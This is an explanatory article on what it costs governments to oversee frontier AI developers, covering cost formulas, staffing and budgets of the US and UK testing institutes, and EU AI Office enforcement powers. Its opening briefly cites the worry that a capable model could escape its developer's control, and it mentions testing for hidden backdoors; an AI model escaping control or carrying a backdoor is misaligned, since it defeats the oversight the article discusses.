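# What it costs to regulate a handful of frontier AI developers

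## The argument that few developers means cheap regulation

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments have begun to write rules specifically for these companies because they worry that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on the makers of the most capable models, and some American states have since passed their own laws.

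Regulation costs money because a public body has to hire people to oversee the companies, and the companies have to do the work that the rules demand. It may also delay products. Supporters of frontier regulation argue that these costs would be low because there are very few companies to regulate. Training the largest models is so expensive that only a handful of firms do it, so they say a rule aimed at those firms would spare everyone else and a small regulator could keep up with them.

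This argument conflates the number of firms with the cost of overseeing each one. There could be only a few firms, each of them expensive to oversee.

### Where the argument comes from

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Each operation is called a FLOP, and the total used in training is a rough measure of the model's size. The AI Act applies a FLOP threshold to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. If training a GPAI model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, and its provider carries the extra duties.

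*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. These estimates assume a low rental price for chips and leave out staff and experiments. Costs at the frontier have grown a great deal since. According to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover far more than one training run, but they give an idea of what it now costs to stay at the frontier.

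*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and, if the risks grew, perhaps licences for developing or releasing a model. The paper lists the small number of developers among its assumptions. It argues that regulating highly capable models is easier as long as building them takes large resources, and that if millions of actors could build them, governments might do better to regulate uses and prepare defences. An appendix on definitions suggests exempting every model below 10^26 FLOP to avoid overburdening small and academic developers. It adds that computing power is expensive enough for a developer's use of it to track its ability to pay for compliance.

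Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the cost claim more directly. They proposed training compute as a first filter because it is easy to calculate, a developer knows it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. They argued that such a filter can reduce "both compliance burdens for regulatees and enforcement costs for regulators". But the filter saves money only in deciding whom to examine. For the examination itself, they recommended testing what the model can do, and they acknowledged that such tests take significant effort, that regulators might lack the expertise to run them, and that no mature market of outside testers existed.

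The threshold that decides which developers are regulated also costs more to apply than it appears to once companies have a reason to stay under it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) gave the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of a stronger model that, they said, had served as its teacher. They proposed an itemised, auditable account of all the computing and money that went into a model. Such accounts take staff time to write and, at the regulator, to review.

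The small number of developers is part of the case for basing regulation on companies rather than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argued that the law should cover, for instance, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and they counted five to ten such frontier firms in the United States. Annual spending is easier to track than the technical details of training, and a regulator need not audit a company's training practices to learn whether the law applies. A high enough threshold exempts start-ups and directs "the government's scarce regulatory resources" to where they matter most.

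They also considered two objections. The first was that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They replied that courts and bank supervisors have long experience with this tactic, and that it would be obvious among so few firms. The second, which they found harder, was that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, which the threshold would miss. They admitted they had no very good answer to this. The cost argument also fails in that case, because regulators would no longer have only a few firms to oversee.

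On cost, these three papers support less than the short answer suggests. The best-supported claim is that a high threshold spares smaller firms. It is also plausible that the covered firms can afford to comply, but that doesn't show how much they would spend or whether the money would be well spent. The claim that a small regulator would be enough is the weakest, because none of the papers estimates a regulator's budget.

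### Three kinds of cost

Administrative cost is what a public body spends on staff, computing, contracts and legal work to oversee companies. Compliance cost is what a company spends only because a rule requires it. Indirect costs are losses that don't appear in a compliance budget, such as losses from delaying a release or keeping a product out of a market.

Compliance cost includes only what a developer spends beyond what it would have spent anyway, and frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities without a law requiring it. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that some companies had already reported the results of such tests, two years before the EU could enforce its own testing duties. Suppose a developer spends 10 million a year on tests, and a new law requires tests that cost 12 million (both figures are invented). The compliance cost is 2 million, and counting all 12 million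 would make the law look six times as expensive as it is.

Nobody can observe the 10 million baseline once the law is in force. Without the law, pressure from a rival might have led the developer to cut its testing to 4 million, in which case the law costs 8 million and also leads to much more testing. Or the developer may have raised its spending early because it expected the law, so that the baseline already includes part of the law's cost. Fees can also distort the total. If a regulator charges the firms it oversees, adding its budget to their spending counts the fees twice.

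Indirect costs are the hardest to estimate, and they need not fall as the number of firms falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a single AI system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely on. If a rule delays an improvement to that system by a month, all of its users wait, including small companies that the rule exempts. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that any cost on developers slows innovation, other things equal. They still tentatively thought the balance was favourable, because smaller companies could build on checked models with more confidence, and because a public backlash after an accident would also slow innovation. They also worried that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them.

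### A formula for the regulator's bill

Administrative cost is the easiest of the three to reason about. As a first approximation:

regulator's cost = F + n × c

F is the fixed cost of staff who understand how developers train and test models, computers for running tests, and secure storage for companies' secrets. The number of firms is n, and c is the cost of overseeing each one, including reading its reports, meeting its staff and following up on incidents.

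As an invented example, if the fixed cost F is 20 million a year and the cost per firm c is 2 million, regulating five firms costs 30 million, or 6 million each, and regulating fifty costs 120 million, or 2.4 million each. The few-developers argument is right that fewer firms cost less to regulate in total, but cutting the number of firms tenfold cuts the total cost only fourfold. Two thirds of the cost of regulating five firms is fixed, and if one of them went out of business, the regulator would save only 2 million.

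So the size of F matters a great deal, and there are reasons to expect it to be large. The expertise a regulator needs depends on how hard the technology is and hardly at all on how many companies sell it, so a regulator watching one frontier developer would need nearly the same experts as one watching ten. Without those experts, the regulator would know less about a company's models than the company does. Anderljung and colleagues warned that this information asymmetry can lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Money may not solve this quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought technical competence would stay scarce in government even with an unlimited budget.

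The cost per firm, c, also depends on what the rules require. Ball and Ramakrishnan left the content of the rules open and described a range from regular disclosure to something like the oversight of nuclear power plants, with site licences and continuous inspection. For the same number of firms, c could differ many times over across that range.

The formula also leaves out testing. A regulator that checks models for itself has a cost that depends on how many models it tests in a year (m), in how many risk areas (r), such as biological weapons or hacking, and on the price of one test in one area (t):

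regulator's cost = F + n × c + m × r × t

If t is half a million, which is again an invented figure, the cost of regulating the same five firms can triple.

| Firms | Models tested per year | Risk areas | Total cost | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | none | 30 million | 6 million |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 45 million | 9 million |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 90 million | 18 million |
| 50 | none | none | 120 million | 2.4 million |

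Both m and r could increase. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers repeat a light version of their risk assessment about every three months after release, and again before any large update, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. A regulator that wants to check those assessments would have to follow the same schedule.

How fast m grows depends partly on what counts as a separate model. Heim and Koessler thought that evaluating every adapted version of a model afresh would be extremely burdensome, and recommended periodic tests instead. Casper and colleagues suggested that lawmakers might regulate developers or whole families of models, to avoid repeating the same procedure for near-identical models. Better tools could also lower t by automating more of the testing, but none of these measures would change F.

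### How many firms and models there are

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of GPAI models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Until the list appears, the best guide is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which used developers' announcements, test scores and hardware to identify 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that probably fall below that threshold but might not.

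The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them, and the rest belong to xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Many of the training compute figures are rough because developers often don't disclose them. Epoch AI inferred some from test scores, using a method that was off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. The list stops in mid-2025, so the number of models is certainly higher now. Duties under EU law apply to models on the EU market, so not every company listed necessarily has them.

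Twelve developers is more than a handful, but still few by the standards of most regulators. The first formula, with the invented figures, gives 44 million a year for twelve.

The EU regulates more than a handful of developers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on GPAI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. The Commission has not published the full list, so that figure is uncertain, but it is plausible because the Act also puts lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on providers of GPAI models below the systemic-risk threshold. Each of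 those firms should cost less to oversee than a frontier developer, but they still add to the cost of regulation.

The number of models is set to grow much faster than the number of firms at the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528. But in the median projection, only about 11 new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the computing power of that year's largest training run. A threshold that rises with the largest run would therefore keep covering only a few models, while a fixed one would cover more and more models behind the frontier.

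Heim and Koessler warned that falling computing costs would bring smaller companies under regulation and make oversight more expensive. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years for AI chips. On that trend, the $7 million training run of 2024 costs roughly half as much now, which firms of ordinary size can afford. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep its list of firms short, but Heim and Koessler pointed out that cheaper chips do not make a model of a given size any safer. The regulator would therefore be accepting more risk to reduce its oversight costs.

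## Staff and budgets at the US and UK testing institutes

Two governments already pay people to test frontier models, so some real figures can replace the invented ones in that formula. The US has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both date from 2023 and were previously called the AI Safety Institute.

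Neither institute is a regulator, so their budgets show roughly what a government pays to understand frontier models, excluding the cost of writing or enforcing rules.

### What the institutes do

Each institute builds tests for dangerous abilities, runs them on new models and advises its government on the results. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, stressed in a 2026 proposal for funding the American centre that running a test takes much more than feeding questions to a model. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps, so testers have to try several set-ups to find out what the model can do at its best. They also have to read the output, sometimes hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because the score alone doesn't show whether a model reached the right answer by trying every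 possibility, which takes little skill, or failed because the question contained a mistake.

The UK's funding for AISI pays for research such as a comparison of the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Hacking skills that only a handful of firms can build into their models today will therefore probably be available to anyone within about half a year, so a regulator that watches only those firms has about that long to act on what it finds.

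AISI's advice can go directly to the Prime Minister. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to Andy Burnham about the growing risks, and the institute published the letter as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham had asked AISI to publish it.

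Neither institute has statutory power over developers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records two exchanges about whether the British government would give AISI such powers. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether it planned to, and the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. She made no commitment to give AISI powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions", and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same answer. Even after AISI's warning in November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office described Burnham as asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

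The American centre can likewise download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but it needs an agreement with the developer to test a closed one before release. Its existence is less secure than AISI's because it rests on decisions by the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The money would still have to come from a separate appropriations act.

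### What a fully staffed American centre would cost

The most detailed public estimate for either institute comes from IFP, which concluded that the American centre needs $84 million a year. Its researchers took the centre's tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and sorted them into four workstreams. After talking to organisations that test models and looking at staffing at similar bodies such as AISI, they estimated how many people each workstream needs.

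IFP's estimate starts with the cost of one employee. It multiplies a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary civil-service grade in Washington in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other overhead. The multiplier is based on NIST's accounts for 2025, when the agency's internal running costs, excluding grants and outside contracts, were 1.78 times its salary bill. The result is $351,360, which IFP rounded to about $350,000. Dividing each workstream's cost by that figure gives the approximate number of posts.

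| Workstream | Cost per year | Posts at $350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5M | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6M | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7M | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2M | 29 |
| Total | $52.0M | about 149 |

Nearly half of the money goes on building tests and standards, and only about a quarter on monitoring and on running the tests.

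The remaining $32 million comes from four additions. IFP assumed the centre would need one support post (leaders, operations staff and people who brief officials) for every six to ten specialists, a ratio it based on AISI and on METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It then added 10% to the salary bill for other overheads. Finally, it added 10% of that new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing.

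The published ratios of one support post for every ten specialists and one for every six give totals of about $74 million and $79 million. To reach $84 million, the centre would need about 36 support posts, or one for every four specialists.

| | 1 support post per 10 specialists | 1 per 6 | 1 per 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | $52.0M | $52.0M | $52.0M |
| Support staff | $5.2M | $8.7M | $12.7M |
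| Other overheads (10%) | $5.7M | $6.1M | $6.5M |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | $6.3M | $6.7M | $7.1M |
| Computing (8%) | $5.0M | $5.3M | $5.7M |
| Total (rounded) | $74M | $79M | $84M |

IFP's wording is also inconsistent. Its summary gives the need as "at least $84 million annually", but the heading above its detailed calculation reads "up to $84M". "Up to" fits the published ratios better, which makes $84 million the top of a range. The difference of $5 million to $10 million is too small to affect whether the centre is affordable.

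Some assumptions push the estimate up. IFP applied the same $350,000 to every post, including administrators, who cost less than engineers. The 10% added for other overheads may also count some costs twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal running costs. Without that 10%, the $84 million estimate falls to about $76 million.

Other assumptions lower the estimate. IFP used a flat salary at the top of the ordinary scale, but acknowledged that senior researchers cost more and recommended using special hiring powers to pay them above the scale. It also assumed, optimistically, that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers could build the first set and then move on to other work. A test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and models are improving fast. IFP's proposal opens with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models from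 Anthropic and OpenAI whose hacking abilities caught the federal government largely unprepared. If engineers had to rebuild the tests every year or two, the $24.6 million workstream would become a permanent expense and might well grow.

The computing budget looks small too. The centre has under $6 million a year for every test on every model, including repeated runs with different scaffolding. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. The centre's computing budget for the whole year would cover about an hour and a quarter of that spending. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so the centre doesn't need to spend nearly as much as a developer. But its budget leaves little room for long tests in which a model works on its own for days.

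### What the cheaper version leaves out

IFP also estimated the cost of a "limited" centre, the smallest it thought would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan, at $26 million a year. At the same ratios, that would pay for about 57 people, including support staff, compared with about 185 in the full version.

The limited centre would keep the core safety work. It would test whether new American and foreign models can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or with hacking, and whether they contain hidden backdoors or Chinese Communist Party propaganda. It would also write baseline standards and do basic research on how other countries use AI.

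The centre would lose most of the work that depends on other organisations. It would not collaborate with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or run hackathons to bring in outside talent. It could do little to help the intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI projects, or to help set up a planned network through which banks, utilities and other critical companies would report AI-enabled attacks to each other. It could not help add AI incidents to industry's emergency response standards or help developers protect their models from theft. It would meet industry and other partners twice a year.

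A regulator of frontier developers could easily give up hackathons, but incident response is harder to give up, because a regulator most needs people who already know the company and its models during an accident or an attack. The limited centre would also run fewer tests, and run them less often. Neither version puts many people on measuring models' general abilities, because IFP thought industry already did that well, so even the $84 million centre would rely largely on the companies and other outsiders for those tests.

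### What the estimate means for the formula

The formula divided a regulator's cost into a fixed cost, a cost per firm and a cost per test. IFP based its estimate on the centre's tasks, and the result barely depends on the number of developers, which supports the suspicion that the fixed cost is large. The invented example assumed a fixed cost of 20 million a year, and IFP's estimate for the whole centre is about four times that.

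Some of the $84 million would pay for promoting American standards abroad and tracking China's progress, rather than for overseeing developers. Building tests, running them and monitoring the field would account for $38.3 million of the $52.0 million in specialist staff costs. Adding a proportional share of the other costs brings this to about $62 million. But the estimate leaves out other people a regulator needs, such as inspectors, investigators and lawyers who can defend its decisions in court.

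The estimate also gives a rough cost per test. Suppose the full centre tested 20 models a year in six risk areas, as in the busiest case in the earlier table. Those 120 tests would be funded from the $13.7 million workstream, which comes to about $22 million with its share of support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. That is about $184,000 per test, and the true figure should be lower because the workstream also pays for other monitoring. Running tests may therefore cost less than the invented figure of half a million in the earlier example, provided that somebody has already paid to build them.

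Even the full amount is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter, and IFP compared it to the price of a single F-35. On this evidence, a regulator for frontier AI would be cheap in the sense that a rich government could easily afford one, yet the American government has spent strikingly little.

### The money the American centre has had

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million. The centre also had a $10 million loan to spend over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP counted half of the loan in 2026, for a total of about $15 million. That slightly overstates what was available for testing frontier models, because the fund made the loan before the Action Plan, for the narrower purpose of helping agencies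 use AI safely.

The two years of loan money ended in September 2026. In November, the Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (2026) by Gates and Szakal, two NIST officials. IFP gave the request as $27 million, but NIST's own figure is safer to use. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models and assessing the state of AI progress. The full $28.0 million is slightly more than IFP's limited centre would cost. IFP pointed out that officials had drawn up the request before Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

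At IFP's rates, each employee costs the centre about $454,000 a year, including overheads, contracts and computing. The table divides each budget by that figure to estimate how many staff it could fund. The centre's actual headcount may differ.

| Budget | Amount | People it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10M | 22 |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15M | 33 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26M | 57 |
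| Request for 2027 | $28M | 62 |
| IFP's full centre | $84M | 185 |

The centre does not have the $28 million yet. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate's version of the spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November, and the committee had not formally considered it. Until Congress passes a full-year bill, agencies normally keep spending at about the previous year's level, which for the centre is about $10 million without the loan. The 2026 spending act was also late. The House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) shows that President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded. A new agency that learns its budget this late has trouble making job offers to the people it wants, who have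 other offers.

NIST would also have to fund the increase from a shrinking budget. The request would cut its laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House version would cut them to $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. That weakens one of IFP's suggestions, that NIST move money to the centre from its main research account, which IFP described as about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Gates and Szakal's figures show that about a third of the account's $1.25 billion in 2026 went on projects that Congress had earmarked. To raise the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million, NIST would have to take about 8% of what was left for its laboratories, which already faced a cut of almost 14%.

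IFP listed other ways to support the centre. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could buy tests from the centre or lend it staff, though IFP thought this would not be enough even for the limited version. The EPIC Act, a bill, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. The foundation would bring in money without an annual budget vote, but some of it would come from the industry whose models the centre tests.

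The department does not appear to lack money for AI-related controls in general. The Senate's draft includes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports of sensitive technology such as advanced chips, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 15 times the request for the testing centre. The two bodies are not alike, since the bureau covers many technologies and can penalise companies, but the comparison shows that Congress will fund technology oversight that it considers essential.

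### Directors, publication and the White House

The American centre has had trouble with leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. A part-time leader is a serious handicap for a body that depends on persuading companies to cooperate and experts to take a pay cut.

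The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press story does not give a reason. The halt matters for cost because the government is still paying for the tests, but the public, other countries and outside researchers no longer get the results. IFP's estimate included $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with others, and IFP argued that tests have limited impact if the results stay inside the agency.

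The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If the centre has about 22 staff, as its appropriation would suggest, the three officials make up about one in seven.

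In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information had relied on officials in the White House and the Commerce Department, so the two accounts come from different sources. They agree on the direction of the change, but neither is based on a published order.

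Critics of the move told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and that politics might affect decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons. Others thought that being closer to the President would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case gives the second view some support. AISI's directors advise the Prime Minister directly, and this led to a public warning in November 2026. But Burnham wanted that letter published, and AISI would be in a weaker position with a Prime Minister who did not. No law guarantees either institute's right to publish. The American centre had already stopped publishing by August, before the transfer was reported, so the move to the White House cannot fully explain the halt.

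OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and the industry has not been pushing to keep it small. A company can have good reasons to want a competent tester in government, since its customers will trust a clean result from one more than the company's own word. It may also prefer a tester with no powers to a regulator that has them.

### AISI's budget

The British institute has had far more money. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of a £2 billion AI package that runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. If spread evenly over those four years, AISI's share is £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. This matches the Associated Press's statement that the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth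 of the British institute's annual budget. IFP thinks the American centre needs a budget close to the British one.

In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161 million. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. If it covers the three financial years from 2027-28, it adds £40 million a year and brings AISI's annual budget to about £100 million. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller.

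IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That looks much too high, because the American federal budget is only about four times the size of Britain's public spending. An equal share would be around $320 million based on AISI's original funding, and still well below $850 million with the new funding included. On either estimate, the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, spends a far smaller share of its budget than Britain does, and about an eighth as much in cash terms.

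AISI's work is growing along with its budget. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI pays to build its tests only once, so they become better value as more governments rely on them, but each new government also gives the same staff more work.

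Part of the new British funding comes from AI developers. The October package included a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and free use of OpenAI and Anthropic models worth up to £200 million at list prices. Google DeepMind and a biology company, Basecamp Research, are also partners. The lab is a national-security project that will use AI to detect biological threats, not evaluate these companies' models. Arrangements like this make a government's costs look lower than they are and increase its dependence on the firms that AISI examines.

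AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, gives no headcount, share of technical staff or turnover rate, but the institute's budget allows a rough estimate of headcount. If the average employee earns £105,000, the middle of the technical pay range, and the multiplier and ratios in IFP's model apply, each employee costs about £245,000 a year and £60 million pays for about 245 people. The true number could be lower because AISI also awards research grants, which would take a larger share of its budget than IFP allowed, or higher because many support staff earn less than £105,000. The estimate is about 11 times the number of people that $10 million would pay for at the American centre.

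### Pay, and how AISI hires anyway

AISI usually advertises technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate). The top of that range is almost the same as the $195,200 that IFP used for the American centre, which is the ceiling for an expert on the ordinary US pay scale.

Leading labs pay much more than AISI. They have commonly advertised research posts in San Francisco at salaries above $300,000 plus shares, and the most sought-after researchers earn many times that. A $300,000 salary is 1.5 times the top of AISI's range and more than three times the bottom. Someone with a few years' experience who could work at either place can give up well over $100,000 a year in salary alone by joining AISI.

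Public bodies cannot offer shares, but a government could close part of this gap quite cheaply by raising salaries. If the American centre paid all 149 of IFP's specialists $300,000 instead of $195,200, its salary bill would rise by about $15.6 million a year, less than a fifth of the $84 million. The main obstacle is the civil-service pay scale. Officials who pay a young engineer more than the head of the agency have to justify it to their other staff and the public. Special hiring authorities exist, but they take time to use and cover only a limited number of senior people.

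To pay more than the scale allows, AISI pays employees a "technical talent allowance" along with their base salary. It also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, calculated on base salary alone. For example, an employee paid £145,000, of which £70,000 is base salary (an invented split), would receive a pension contribution of about £20,300, or 14% of total pay.

Most of the benefits AISI offers recruits are non-monetary. It tells applicants they will have access to several frontier models before release and plenty of computing power to study them. Few universities can offer such early access, and a researcher at a lab normally sees only that lab's unreleased models. AISI also promises freedom to follow research ideas without pressure to ship a product, chances to publish, and direct influence on how governments handle AI. These benefits cost little money, but they depend on companies continuing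 to share their models voluntarily. If a major developer stopped, AISI would lose access to that developer's models and some of its appeal to recruits.

AISI has also made hiring less bureaucratic. Technical applicants go through skills tests and two to four interviews, and AISI does not insist on the set answer format used in much of the civil service. It can sponsor visas for people of almost any nationality in technical jobs, while other posts follow the civil service's nationality rules. However, the intermediate levels of security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A newly arrived researcher may therefore be unable to work for years on the most sensitive threats, such as biological weapons, for which a government has the strongest reason to have its own experts.

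AISI has not kept all the senior people it recruited. Its careers page still carries endorsements from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, but lists them as former chief scientist and former research director. In September 2026 the government appointed another senior figure, Jade Leung, as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These changes are not evidence of turnover among the rest of the staff. Some movement between government, universities and labs is healthy, because people who have worked at a lab know how developers train and test models in practice, which a regulator cannot learn from published documents.

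Frequent departures are still a problem for a small body. A bank regulator can replace an examiner from a large pool of accountants, but very few people have run safety tests on unreleased models. When one of them leaves for a lab, the government loses knowledge it paid for, and the lab gains someone who knows how the government's tests work. A larger budget would help only if the institutes were also free to raise salaries, and it would take time, since new recruits need months to learn the job and may wait even longer for security clearance. The AI Office in Brussels is hiring from the same small pool.

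## The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Like the British and American institutes, it studies new models and builds tests for them, but it also enforces the AI Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, so it can't hand a difficult case to a national regulator.

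A testing institute that finds a dangerous ability in a model can report it and stop there. The AI Office has to show that the developer broke a particular rule, hear the developer's defence, and be ready to justify its decision to judges. In exchange, it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines, as a law firm's note, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), sets out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

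### From a request for information to a fine

If the Office suspected that a developer had released a model without properly testing whether it could help hackers, it would normally start by talking to the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission question-and-answer page, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, and the Office has held them since 2025. These talks need staff who know how developers test models. An official who didn't know how much scaffolding affects a test score might accept a weak test as evidence that a model is safe.

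If talks don't settle the matter, the Office can send a formal request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers can draft most of that, but engineers have to decide what to ask for and read the answers. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores both risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

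The Office can also test the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, raises a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Commission must first issue a decision requiring access. Under the rules of procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the decision must specify the tools, components and conditions of access, and it can set a minimum speed for the model's responses. Access can extend to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers did. Engineers have to write these demands and run the tests, and security specialists have to protect the material.

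The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, but vetting them also takes work. Officials have to check whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI company, has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months, and can keep secrets safe. The developer can object to the choice. These checks probably shrink the pool considerably, because many of the people who know how to test an unreleased model learned it by working with a developer.

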